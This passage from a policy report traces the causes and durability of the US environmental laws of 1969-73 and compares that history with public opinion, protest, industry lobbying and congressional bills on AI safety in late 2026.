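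Finally, the full equation for laws uses ten factors to explain only 30 years of data, and many of these factors grew together. The number of active organisations rose from 92 to 503 over the period, and hearings multiplied too, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other. One estimate also looks wrong, because stronger public support for environmental action predicts fewer laws once the equation includes hearings. The paper suggests that opinion worked through hearings, but that would reduce its estimated effect to about zero, not make it negative.

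### Whom historians credit

Grossmann (2010) avoided these problems in *Policy Change Networks, 1945-2008* by relying on specialists who had already studied each policy in depth. His research assistants read 85 histories covering eight areas of federal policy. They listed every change since 1945 that a historian called significant and tried to explain, along with every person or organisation the historian credited for it. He then linked people who shared credit for the same change.

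For the environment, the assistants used seven books, which gave 162 explanations and credited 81 people and organisations. The most frequent names were the EPA, Edmund Muskie and John Blatnik, a Minnesota Democrat in the House. Historians gave Blatnik part of the credit for the clean air, clean water, pesticide and endangered species laws. When Grossmann ranked everyone by how many links they had to others, the top seven were all members of Congress, including Muskie, Henry Jackson and Gaylord Nelson. No campaign group made the top ten. He concluded that policymakers had mostly acted on their own in changing environmental policy.

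Historians do credit outside groups when they think those groups mattered. In civil rights, they credited the NAACP with 14 changes, more than anyone else, and President Johnson with 10. So the absence of environmental groups from the top of the list probably reflects something about environmental policy, and not only the habits of historians.

For his book *Artists of the Possible*, Grossmann expanded the project to 268 books and articles on 14 policy areas, covering 790 policy changes and 1,306 credited actors. Advocacy groups received more credit in the larger tally. In the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), he names the environment, civil rights, and housing as the three areas where historians most often credit advocacy groups.

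Both findings can be true. The 2010 ranking depends on who appears repeatedly and alongside whom, while the later figure is the share of changes for which historians credit any advocacy group. If the Sierra Club helped with one change, the Wilderness Society with another and NRDC with a third, groups would have contributed to many changes without any one of them ranking beside Muskie. Both tallies also run past 2000, by which time the environmental groups were far bigger than in 1970. In the Sunlight Foundation's *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking* (2014), Grossmann explains that the most influential groups generally have long experience in Washington and many lobbyists of their own; the environmental law groups had neither in 1970.

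Historians gave the public much less credit than politicians or interest groups. According to Good Authority's *How policymakers ignore the public's priorities*, for half of the 790 changes no historian mentioned public opinion, elections, media coverage or events as a cause. In a post with the political scientist Dara Strolovich, Grossmann added that historians give public interest groups partial credit for a third of the changes. Strolovich and Grossmann thought such groups rarely change votes but do influence which issues Congress addresses and what the bills say.

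The tally is a doubtful measure of causes. Grossmann points out that his results will share any bias historians have in common, and that he included only policies that changed, so industry's successes in preventing change don't appear. His method also records only named people and organisations, so a senator can appear in the tally but the thousands of people who ran Earth Day in their own towns can't.

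The ranking may also favor insiders such as Leon Billings, whose memos and interviews make their part easier to document. With only seven books on the environment, one author's interests can shift the ranking too. One of the seven, Paul Milazzo's *Unlikely Environmentalists*, is a history of how Congress came to regulate water pollution, which may be why Blatnik did so well. The tally is decent evidence of who designed the laws, but weak evidence of whether those people would have won a majority in a year when nobody was worried about pollution.

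### Other countries in the same years

Several other rich democracies acted on pollution at about the same time, which helps separate causes specific to the United States from shared ones.

| Country | Main government action | Pressure at home beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Environmental protection agency, 1967; Environmental Protection Act, 1969 | Scientists' warnings about mercury and acid rain |
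| Britain | Department of the Environment, 1970; Control of Pollution Act, 1974 | Modest, though a tanker wreck off Cornwall in 1967 drew wide attention |
| Japan | Fourteen pollution laws in one session, late 1970; Environment Agency, 1971 | Victims' lawsuits, local protests, opposition gains in the cities |
| West Germany | National environment programme, 1971; federal air pollution law, 1974 | Little, and the mass protests came later |

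Neither Earth Day nor the race between Nixon and Muskie can explain why Sweden opened an environmental agency in 1967, so a more general cause must have affected all five countries. The most likely causes are two decades of fast growth, which had put more cars, chemicals and smoke where people lived, and voters who had become rich enough to care about pollution. Christopher Schroeder made the same point about American incomes in his account of the self-interested voter. Politicians and scientists in these countries were also reading about the same disasters.

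The best evidence for crediting popular pressure comes from Japan. Residents of Minamata, where a chemical company had discharged mercury into the bay, had been falling ill since the 1950s, and by 1969 victims of four notorious pollution cases had gone to court. Tokyo elected a governor backed by the Socialists and Communists in 1967, and in 1969 it adopted pollution rules stricter than the national ones. In July 1970, schoolgirls in Tokyo collapsed during a smog episode. That winter the Liberal Democrats, who had governed since 1955, held a special session known as the Pollution Diet. It deleted a clause from the 1967 pollution law that required environmental protection to be in harmony with economic development.

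But public pressure in Japan also worked partly through rivalry between politicians, because the governing party was losing control of the cities to opponents who campaigned on pollution. Japan looks like the United States in that respect, except that the Japanese protesters included people who had been poisoned by pollution and who named the companies responsible.

West Germany's case suggests the opposite. After the 1969 election the new interior minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, took up environmental protection before there was much of a movement demanding it. His officials modelled their word for it, *Umweltschutz*, on the English term. The occupation of a nuclear building site at Wyhl, which did a great deal to create the German movement, came in 1975, after the main laws had passed. A government can evidently write pollution laws without mass protest, at least if other governments are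 doing so too.

Swedish regulators licensed factories one by one and asked for what was technically feasible and economically reasonable. British inspectors negotiated privately with each company over the "best practicable means" of cutting its smoke. Congress wrote percentage cuts in emissions and deadlines into the statute and let citizens sue. In *The Hare and the Tortoise* (1980), a comparison of American and Swedish clean air policy, the political scientist Lennart Lundqvist traced the American leap to a system that rewards politicians for promising quick results, whereas Swedish officials settled the rules with industry first.

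John Dryzek and four colleagues compared the United States, Britain, Germany and Norway in *Green States and Social Movements* (2003). They argue that a movement gets what it wants when its aims match something the government needs for its own survival, such as economic growth or public order. Around 1970 the American government needed legitimacy because the Vietnam War and the counterculture had turned many young people against it. Environmental protection offered Nixon a way to win back the moderates and isolate the radicals. On this account, the United States did more to protect the environment than the other three because its government needed legitimacy more.

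David Frank, Ann Hironaka and Evan Schofer looked for the cause outside individual countries. In an article of 2000 in the *American Sociological Review*, they tracked five signs of environmental protection around the world during the twentieth century:

- national parks
- local chapters of international environmental associations
- membership of intergovernmental environmental bodies
- laws requiring environmental impact assessments
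- environment ministries

They estimated how quickly countries adopted each one and found that the spread of international norms and organisations predicted adoption better than a country's own wealth or pollution. They argued that governments came to see environmental protection as something any proper state does, and copied the standard model.

Dryzek's account explains the American laws better than diffusion does, because diffusion does not easily explain why a country acts first. More than a hundred countries now require impact assessments, but Congress had no foreign statute to copy when Jackson's staff wrote the clause in 1969. Few international institutions existed to spread such ideas before the 1972 United Nations conference in Stockholm. Diffusion does explain the countries that followed well. Japan, for instance, adopted the American limits on car exhaust and enforced them while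 Congress was postponing its own.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since foreign influence can also help protesters at home. Evans, Schofer and Hironaka (2020) examine how international organisations support domestic environmental protest. This is more relevant to Nigeria, one of their examples, than to the United States in 1970.

Dryzek's theory also has a weakness, because a government's need for legitimacy is hard to measure separately from its actions and therefore easy to find in hindsight. Jorling's recollection that Congress wanted to prove Washington could still do something is evidence for the theory, but it is one participant's memory. Whitaker's memos on the Senate's clean air bill are about votes and the risk of looking soft on pollution, concerns that can be explained without a theory of the state.

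### Who credits what

The table lists these studies alongside scholars' accounts based on the legislative record. The last column is a judgement of how strong each one is as evidence about the laws of 1969–73, regardless of its value for other periods.

| Author | Main cause credited | Evidence | Confidence for 1969–73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnone | Protest, which amplifies public opinion | Yearly counts, 1960–98 | Low |
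| Johnson and colleagues | Movement organisations, by way of hearings | Yearly counts, 1961–90 | Moderate for hearings, low for laws |
| Olzak and Soule | Institutional activity, by way of hearings | Yearly counts, 1961–90 | Moderate for hearings, low for laws |
| Giugni | Protest together with political allies | Spending, 1975–95 | Low, since it starts after the laws |
| Grossmann | Members of Congress and officials | Tally of policy histories | Moderate |
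| Farber | Public-spirited citizens | Earth Day and the lopsided votes | Low to moderate |
| Schroeder | Self-interested voters | Polls, group membership, theory | Moderate |
| Elliott, Ackerman and Millian | Rivalry between Nixon and Muskie | Sequence of clean air bills, game theory | Moderate for clean air, low for the rest |
| Jones | A majority that wanted action before a policy existed | Comparison of clean air bills | Moderate to high for clean air |
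| Dreyfus and Ingram | Jackson's staff and Caldwell | Committee documents, first-hand memory | High for the text of NEPA |
| Dryzek and colleagues | The government's need for legitimacy | Comparison of four countries | Low to moderate |
| Frank, Hironaka and Schofer | Worldwide diffusion | Many countries over a century | Low for the United States |

Much of the disagreement arises because these authors are explaining different things. Jones and Schroeder explain why Congress wanted to act, while Dreyfus and Ingram explain why a particular clause exists. The yearly counts don't explain either very well.

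### Attention, content and enforcement

Broad public concern has the most support as the reason Congress took up the issue. It rose before Congress passed any of the four laws, and Nixon and Muskie did not compete over pollution until voters gave it some weight. Comparison with other countries also favours a cause that rich industrial societies shared.

The evidence that organised protest got Congress started is weaker. NEPA came before Earth Day, and the studies using yearly data link hearings more strongly to organisations and institutional work than to marches. Those studies cannot test whether Earth Day pushed Muskie towards a stronger clean air bill. West Germany's government acted with little prompting from voters, which is a reason for caution about crediting public concern too.

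People inside Congress are by far the best-supported explanation for what the laws said. Historians can trace the environmental impact statement and the 1975 deadline for cutting car emissions to particular people, but no comparable record links any clause to a demonstration. Grossmann's tally supports this conclusion, although it relies on some of the same histories.

Political scientists rank rivalry between politicians second, mainly as a cause of the Clean Air Act. They give much less credit to industry's wish for uniform rules because it can't explain the strict numerical limits.

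Environmental law groups and the courts have the clearest claim to credit for enforcement, because researchers can trace their effects directly, as in the Calvert Cliffs case. Grossmann and Swedlow (2015), in *Judicial Contributions to US National Policy Change since 1945*, found that federal courts made or influenced nearly one in four significant policy changes. Britain and Sweden enforced their environmental rules mostly through inspectors and licensing bodies. Lawsuits became the American method partly because Congress had given citizens the right to bring them.

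## Why the wave ended and how far the laws lasted

After the Endangered Species Act of 1973, Congress passed environmental laws on drinking water in 1974 and on toxic substances and hazardous waste in 1976. Then it nearly stopped. *Global Warming and the Problem of Policy Innovation* (Schroeder 2009) dates the slowdown to about 1976, with one late exception, the Superfund law of 1980, which followed a scandal at Love Canal, a New York neighbourhood built on a chemical dump. But Congress has never repealed any of the four laws of 1969–73.

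### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs predicted the slowdown. He argued that Americans rarely pay attention to any domestic problem for long, even one they haven't solved. He described their attention as moving through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle."

| Stage | What happens, according to Downs | Where the environment fits |
|---|---|---|
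| Pre-problem | Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed | Before the mid-1960s |
| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | Dramatic events frighten people, who believe the country can solve the problem quickly | 1969–72, up to the goal of ending all water pollution by 1985 |
| Realising the cost | People learn that a solution is expensive and that millions of them benefit from the cause | 1973–77, when Congress postponed the car limits |
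| Gradual decline of interest | Some people are discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer issue takes over | The 1970s, after energy and inflation took over |
| Post-problem | Attention stays low, with occasional revivals, but the new institutions keep working | The EPA and the statutes |

Schroeder traces the euphoria to the moon landing of July 1969, which fulfilled a promise President Kennedy had made eight years earlier without knowing exactly how to keep it. A deadline for clean cars looked reasonable to people who had just watched the landing.

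Downs thought that problems go through the cycle when most people don't suffer from them, when a majority or a powerful minority benefits from the cause, and when the problem has stopped being exciting. Smog fits the second condition well, since millions of people caused it by driving and wanted to keep driving. It fits the first badly because nearly everyone in a city breathes the same air, which is partly why Downs expected public interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in most issues.

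### What the polls did after 1970

He was right about salience. Harris polls asked people to name the two or three biggest problems they wanted the government to tackle, without giving them a list. Resources for the Future found that mentions of pollution in these polls dropped sharply after 1970. By 1977 most people named the cost of living and unemployment.

But when Harris asked about pollution directly, people had become more worried. The share who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34 percent in 1973 to 66 percent in the autumn of 1976, and the share for water pollution rose from 40 to 67 percent.

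The cost had not put most people off either. The Opinion Research Corporation asked whether it was more important to pay higher prices and taxes to protect the environment, or to pay less and have more pollution. In 1975, 60 percent chose to pay more, and in 1977, after several years of expensive energy, 68 percent did. Resources for the Future attributed the issue's fall in salience to the press, which had given the environment little prominent coverage since 1972, because answers to open-ended questions tend to follow the news.

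Support for more environmental spending had slackened by 1977, and that summer respondents to a CBS News–*New York Times* poll accepted laxer air pollution laws by 48 to 41 percent if the country got more coal in return. On the whole, though, other troubles seem to have drawn attention away from pollution without changing many people's minds about it, so a member of Congress could vote to delay a deadline without much risk, but voting to abolish the Clean Air Act would still have been politically dangerous.

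Attention to the environment later revived. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows counted two full turns of the media cycle, one after Earth Day and another after 1988. By January 1996 attention had faded again, and Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment* reports that the environment ranked fourteenth when pollsters showed people a list of fifteen national problems. The article calls the environment a "settled" issue that can return to prominence if voters think their leaders are neglecting it.

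### Oil, business and the car deadlines

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States. The following June, Congress passed an energy law that encouraged power plants to burn coal, exempted decisions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA and gave car makers more time to meet emission standards. Congress extended those deadlines again in 1977.

| Required cut in new cars' emissions | 1970 law | 1974 law | 1977 law |
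|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons, 90 percent | 1975 | 1977 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide, 90 percent | 1975 | 1977 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides, 90 percent | 1976 | 1978 | Replaced by a cut of about 75 percent in 1981 |

The EPA granted one-year delays of its own in 1973 and 1975. By the summer of 1977, the companies were about to build 1978 models that did not meet the law, and Congress could either change the law or stop them from selling cars. John Dingell, who had sponsored NEPA in the House, led the effort to relax the limits. The United Auto Workers, which had helped pay for Earth Day, lobbied on the same side as the companies.

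The 1970 deadlines still had an effect. The EPA set interim limits for 1975 models, and manufacturers fitted most of those cars with catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust before it leaves the car. The 90 percent cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide came five or six years late.

Business had also become much better at lobbying. In 1998 Schroeder had left open why companies facing heavy costs failed to stop the laws. In 2009 he answered with the work of the political scientist David Vogel:

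- General Motors' investigation of Nader had made the car companies unpopular.
- Steel mills and car makers cared about different parts of the clean air bill, and no organisation spoke for business as a whole.
- Companies had good relations with Nixon's officials and expected to soften the rules there, so they weren't ready when the Senate's draft took most of that discretion away.

In August 1971 Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer whom Nixon put on the Supreme Court soon afterwards, sent the US Chamber of Commerce a memorandum urging companies to organise and seek political power. The heads of large companies founded the Business Roundtable the next year. For the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, business groups created a joint committee whose priority was to keep the programme protecting areas with clean air out of the statute. They failed. The car industry, which had its workers' support,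 did win a delay in its emission limits, but the business lobby couldn't undo the act.

### What kept the laws in force

Downs observed that institutions created during the enthusiastic stage almost always outlive it. Hogwood (1985) tested the idea on federal organisations and found that the government creates and reshapes them most during the peak of public concern or just after it. Later, it usually replaces them with successors rather than abolishing them outright. The EPA, which opened in December 1970, fits the first finding closely, and it has lasted.

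The deadlines gave the courts something to enforce. In 1973 the EPA gave several states more time than the Clean Air Act allowed, reasoning that they couldn't comply by the deadline. NRDC sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in its favor nine days after hearing the case. According to Legal Planet's *50 Years Ago*, the judges accepted that the Administrator had acted in good faith, but this didn't change their ruling, because the law required clean air by 31 May 1975, with a few defined exceptions.

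Many cities missed that date anyway, and in 1977 Congress gave them until 1982, or 1987 for the hardest cases. The laws have lasted, but when Schroeder wrote in 2009, some 130 million Americans lived in counties that did not meet the standard for ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

The Endangered Species Act survived a similar conflict. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it threatened a small fish, the snail darter. Congress then set up a committee with power to grant exemptions. When the committee refused to exempt the dam, Congress exempted it in a spending bill but left the rule in place for everyone else.

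The laws faced a harder test under Ronald Reagan. His first EPA administrator, Anne Gorsuch, cut the agency's budget and staff, then resigned in 1983 during a fight with Congress over the agency's files on toxic waste. Reagan brought back William Ruckelshaus to restore confidence in the agency. In 1987 Reagan vetoed amendments to the Clean Water Act, and Congress overrode the veto by 401 to 26 in the House and 86 to 14 in the Senate. By then the environmental groups had far more members and lobbyists than in 1970, and many Republicans in Congress still voted with them.

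Legislative inertia also helped the laws last. A bill needs the approval of both chambers and usually the president, which made pollution laws hard to pass before 1970 and hard to repeal later. Congress has not formally reauthorised most of these statutes for decades, but it keeps funding them.

### How the environment became a party issue

As late as 1990, the Senate passed major Clean Air Act amendments by 89 to 11. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, examined what changed in his 2024 report *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*

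AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* sets out the polling by party. In the General Social Survey of the 1970s, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say that the country spent too little on the environment. That gap closed during the 1980s, and in 1990 more than 70 percent of each party wanted more spending. Over the next twenty years Democratic support barely changed, while Republican support fell sharply. On similar questions from Gallup, the gap grew from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021.

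In 2023 the Pew Research Center asked Americans about 21 possible priorities for the president and Congress. Protecting the environment and climate change divided the parties most, with gaps of 47 and 46 points, ten points wider than on any other issue. When Pew surveyed 17 rich democracies and territories in 2021, it found no significant gap on climate in seven of them, and the American gap was almost twice the next largest.

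From these comparisons Heninger infers that particular people's choices caused the split. His history runs roughly as follows:

- In the early 1980s Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. Climate scientists and environmental groups grew close to Democrats like him.
- Reagan nevertheless supported the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, and the Senate ratified it unanimously.
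- In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition to oppose limits on emissions. Conservative think tanks began to publish doubts about climate science, a few at first and then many from 1996.
- In 1993 President Clinton proposed a tax on energy that covered nuclear and hydroelectric power as well as coal. It failed, and Republicans won the House the next year.
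- In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries. Gore helped to negotiate one that did, at Kyoto. Surveys before and after the public debate found no change in overall opinion, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved apart.

In *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a short summary, Heninger blames environmentalists for neglecting Republicans who were still willing to listen. *A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, a mock peer review on the forum LessWrong, accepts his polling but rejects this conclusion. The reviewer found hardly any evidence about environmental groups' choices, as opposed to Gore's and Clinton's, and thought Heninger had reached his conclusion simply by eliminating the other explanations he could think of. The reviewer suggested instead that a clash became unavoidable in the 1990s, when politicians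 first proposed policies that would seriously hurt fossil fuel companies.

The international comparison is weaker evidence for Heninger than it looks. The seven places without a partisan gap were Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. Only Britain produces much oil or gas, so most of them had no large domestic industry with a reason to recruit a party. Britain is a problem for the reviewer's argument because it had such an industry but no partisan gap. Heninger's dates are more persuasive, because they show that Republican voters could support both Reagan and environmental spending.

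*The Republican Reversal* (2018), by the historians James Morton Turner and Andrew Isenberg, puts more weight on ideas. They attribute the party's reversal to the rise of conservative ideology, the mobilisation of interest groups and activists, and changes in the environment and in regulation itself. They deny that companies simply bought Republican politicians. Ranchers, farmers, loggers and landowners had dealt with federal rules themselves and disliked the experience.

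The legal scholar Jonathan Adler, in a review published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praised their attention to ideas but thought they had been too easy on the environmental movement. He notes that the first President Bush signed the most expansive clean air law in American history and got little support from environmental groups. He adds that in 1993 and 1994, when Democrats still controlled the House, majorities from both parties resisted Clinton's energy tax and his grazing reforms.

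His best point is that the parties' membership has changed. Many conservation-minded Republicans in the Northeast have become Democrats, and many western workers in mining and logging have become Republicans. Part of the fall in Republican support in Heninger's polls may therefore come from people changing parties without changing their views of the environment. The General Social Survey interviews different people each time, so its data can't easily separate party switching from changes of opinion.

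Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, found party differences on air pollution and the loss of tropical rainforests similar to those on climate. Heninger counts the results in AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, finding that Congress passed most major environmental laws and amendments from the 1960s to the 1980s and few afterwards. Because he includes amendments, his period ends later than Schroeder's period of new policy. The Senate ratified four environmental treaties unanimously in the 1970s and 1980s, then failed to ratify four that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001.

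### The climate bill of 2009–10

In June 2009 the House passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits under the cap. The vote was 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. The Senate never voted on its version, which its leaders abandoned in July 2010.

The campaign for the bill had resources that the movement of 1970 lacked. Guber and Bosso (2012), in *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment*, describe a coalition that included Ford, BP and the United Auto Workers and spent nearly $100 million by some estimates. The campaign also had a sympathetic president and large Democratic majorities, but the public was not alarmed. In March 2010 Gallup asked people how much they worried about eight environmental problems, and global warming came last, with 28 percent worrying "a great deal", 13 points lower than three years earlier.

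In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed environmental leaders' strategy of bargaining with chief executives over the terms of a bill, which assumed that business support would bring in Republican senators. But Republican voters and activists had turned against climate policy since about 2007, and senators feared them more than they valued the companies' support. The environmental groups had built no organisation in the states to push back. She contrasted them with the successful campaign for Obama's health insurance law, which had organisers in many states.

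The climate writer Joe Romm replied that Skocpol had excused President Obama, who never campaigned hard for the bill. Guber and Bosso, writing earlier, thought the causes were mostly outside the movement's control: the recession, the fight over health care, and an opposition with enough money to stall until the election. They also mention that the coalition hired grassroots organisers, which complicates Skocpol's case, though organisers hired for a single bill may not be what she meant by a movement.

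The vote count helps Skocpol's critics. Many of the Democrats who opposed the bill came from districts that depended on coal or heavy industry, where more organising might have recruited opponents of the bill as well as supporters. Skocpol is probably right that bargaining with companies could not replace voters, but it is much less certain that there were enough supportive voters to organise.

Schroeder had explained the difficulty before the House voted. He doubted that the conditions of 1970 had returned, for several reasons:

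- **Urgency.** In 1970 people feared for their own health. In 2008 six in ten Americans did not expect global warming to threaten their way of life in their lifetimes.
- **Speed.** Congress could promise cleaner cars within five years. The climate bills set targets for 2050.
- **Who pays.** Voters in 1970 thought that industry would bear the cost. By 2008 they expected to pay themselves, and in a poll for a conservative research group 65 percent refused to pay even a penny more for petrol to cut emissions.
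- **Opposition.** Business was ready this time, and members of Congress in safe seats had more to fear from their own party's activists in a primary than from the general election.

The comparison with 1970 also counts against part of Skocpol's argument. The states had few organised groups then either. Muskie and Nixon were responding to broad, mostly unorganised concern, and companies hadn't yet learned to resist it. A movement may need strong local organisation only once its opponents are organised, in which case her argument would hold for 2010 but not for how the earlier laws passed.

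Congress finally passed a large climate law in 2022 by offering subsidies and imposing few costs. No Republican voted for it, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut many of the subsidies.

### What remains at the end of 2026

All four statutes are still in force.

| Law | Last major amendments | Other recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| NEPA | 2023 and December 2026 | Courts and agencies have narrowed the reviews |
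| Clean Air Act | 1990 | Congress added climate grants in 2022 and repealed the largest programme in 2025 |
| Clean Water Act | 1987 | The Supreme Court removed many wetlands from its protection in 2023, and the 2026 permitting act covers its reviews |
| Endangered Species Act | 1988 | The 2026 permitting act covers its reviews |

Most recent changes to clean air policy have not rewritten the 1970 act's main duties. In 2025 President Trump used an exemption clause to give dozens of coal plants two more years to meet limits on toxic emissions. The same year Congress cancelled the federal waivers that let California set stricter car standards, though it left the waiver clause in the statute. The House had insisted on protecting California's exemption in 1967.

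The largest change concerns greenhouse gases. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to limit any pollutant from new cars that contributes to air pollution endangering public health or welfare. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases are pollutants under the act, and in 2009 the EPA found that they endanger the public. This "endangerment finding" gave the agency the legal basis for limiting greenhouse gases. The EPA rescinded the finding on 12 February 2026. Jones (2026), in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, reports that a coalition including Massachusetts and California challenged the decision in March and that the case was still pending on 19 November. Other challengers are contesting the partial repeal of carbon limits for power plants.

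The challengers include the Environmental Defense Fund and the Sierra Club, two of the groups that brought the early lawsuits. In July they, some 20 states and several big cities filed a motion for a 30-day pause. They objected that the EPA had first relied on a report by climate sceptics and then, in the final rule, replaced it with an analysis that nobody outside the agency had seen. Menton (2026) quotes the motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, a blog post hostile to the finding. He suspects the challengers of stalling until a new president takes office in 2029, and in his *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) he complains that the court has been slow to schedule the main arguments.

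Car makers have taken the EPA's side on at least one question. They warned that if a court reinstated the Biden climate standards, they would have to take "drastic actions" to comply, such as restricting sales of petrol cars (Guillén 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). The courts are still checking the EPA on deadlines, much as they did in 1973. In October, appeals judges seemed doubtful that the EPA had properly given oil and gas companies more time to cut methane (Law360, *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*).

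The Supreme Court's reasoning in the endangerment case will matter as much as the result. When the EPA proposed repealing the endangerment finding in 2025, it argued that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people locally or regionally. If the court agrees, no later administration could restore the finding unless Congress amended the act. The EPA also argued that limiting emissions from American cars would do too little for the climate to be worthwhile. If the court upholds the repeal only on that ground, a new administration could make the finding again.

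## What the case implies for public campaigning on AI safety

People who campaign on AI safety think companies may soon build AI systems nobody can control, and many think such systems could kill everyone. They want Congress to impose costs on the companies before that happens. In late 2026 most Americans agreed with the general aim, but very few based their vote on it, much as with pollution in 1968.

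### Wide support, little salience

In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely to say too quickly (76 percent) than Republicans (54 percent). About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, with little difference between the parties. In another survey, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people (Mousicos 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

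AI had little salience in the midterm elections of 3 November. It came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent, in polling afterwards by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan. But when he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies. Adam Mills reports both findings in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). Senior congressional staff had expected other issues to matter more. In a spring survey of them, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6 percent put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, and 93 percent included inflation and the cost of living.

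Pollution was also at 1 percent in a May 1969 poll, and it reached 25 percent two years later. The comparison is rough, because Buchanan asked about votes and the earlier pollsters asked about national problems, but it shows that a figure of 1 percent can rise quickly.

### Small marches and one-sided ballots

The main national protest of the autumn was a walkout on 20 October, run by a new organisation called Irreplaceable, to demand a freeze on AI development. Activists rallied in 50 cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), but only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office. About two dozen had also come to a rally in the city a month earlier (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

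Later crowds were larger. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI work, drew around 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports that hundreds marched through central London on 5 December with Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, and Pull The Plug UK. The first Earth Day had more than 12,000 events, about 240 times the number of places that took part in the October walkout.

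Opponents of data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI, did far better in elections than AI protesters did with street demonstrations. On 3 November the opponents won 40 of 41 local contests, with voters approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejecting 13 that would have helped to build them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both grew more sceptical of data centres as their elections approached.

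### Industry money and three bills

The AI industry is much better organised for elections than the car makers were in 1970. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 with about $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. It supports candidates of both parties who favour light regulation. By the spring of 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies* in Transformer, an AI policy publication.

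In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on the most advanced AI systems:

- **The SAFE AI Act** comes from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make the companies meet safety standards that the government sets. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve. Developers would be liable for unintended things that their models do to third parties.
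- **The MONITOR Act**, by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require a company to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led the original version with her but has not joined the revised one.

Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Its backers published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That day Beyer also started a House caucus on AI safety with George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican (Office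 of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026).

Groups outside Congress have tried to shape AI legislation. In a letter of 16 September to the Senate's leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and no cuts to state powers. Anthropic, a leading AI company that presents itself as safety-minded, has been circulating its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it would delay stronger rules.

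| | 1970 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main national day of action | Over 12,000 events | About 50 cities and campuses |
| Salience | 16.5 percent named an environmental problem unprompted | AI drove 1 percent of votes |
| Party divide among voters | Small | 22 points on whether AI is moving too fast, almost none on human control |
| Support in Congress | Near-unanimous votes | One Republican sponsor across three bills |
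| Rivalry | Nixon and Muskie, both looking to 1972 | No two candidates outbidding each other yet |
| Industry | Unpopular and poorly organised | Large election funds and at least one draft bill |

### What got Congress moving in 2026

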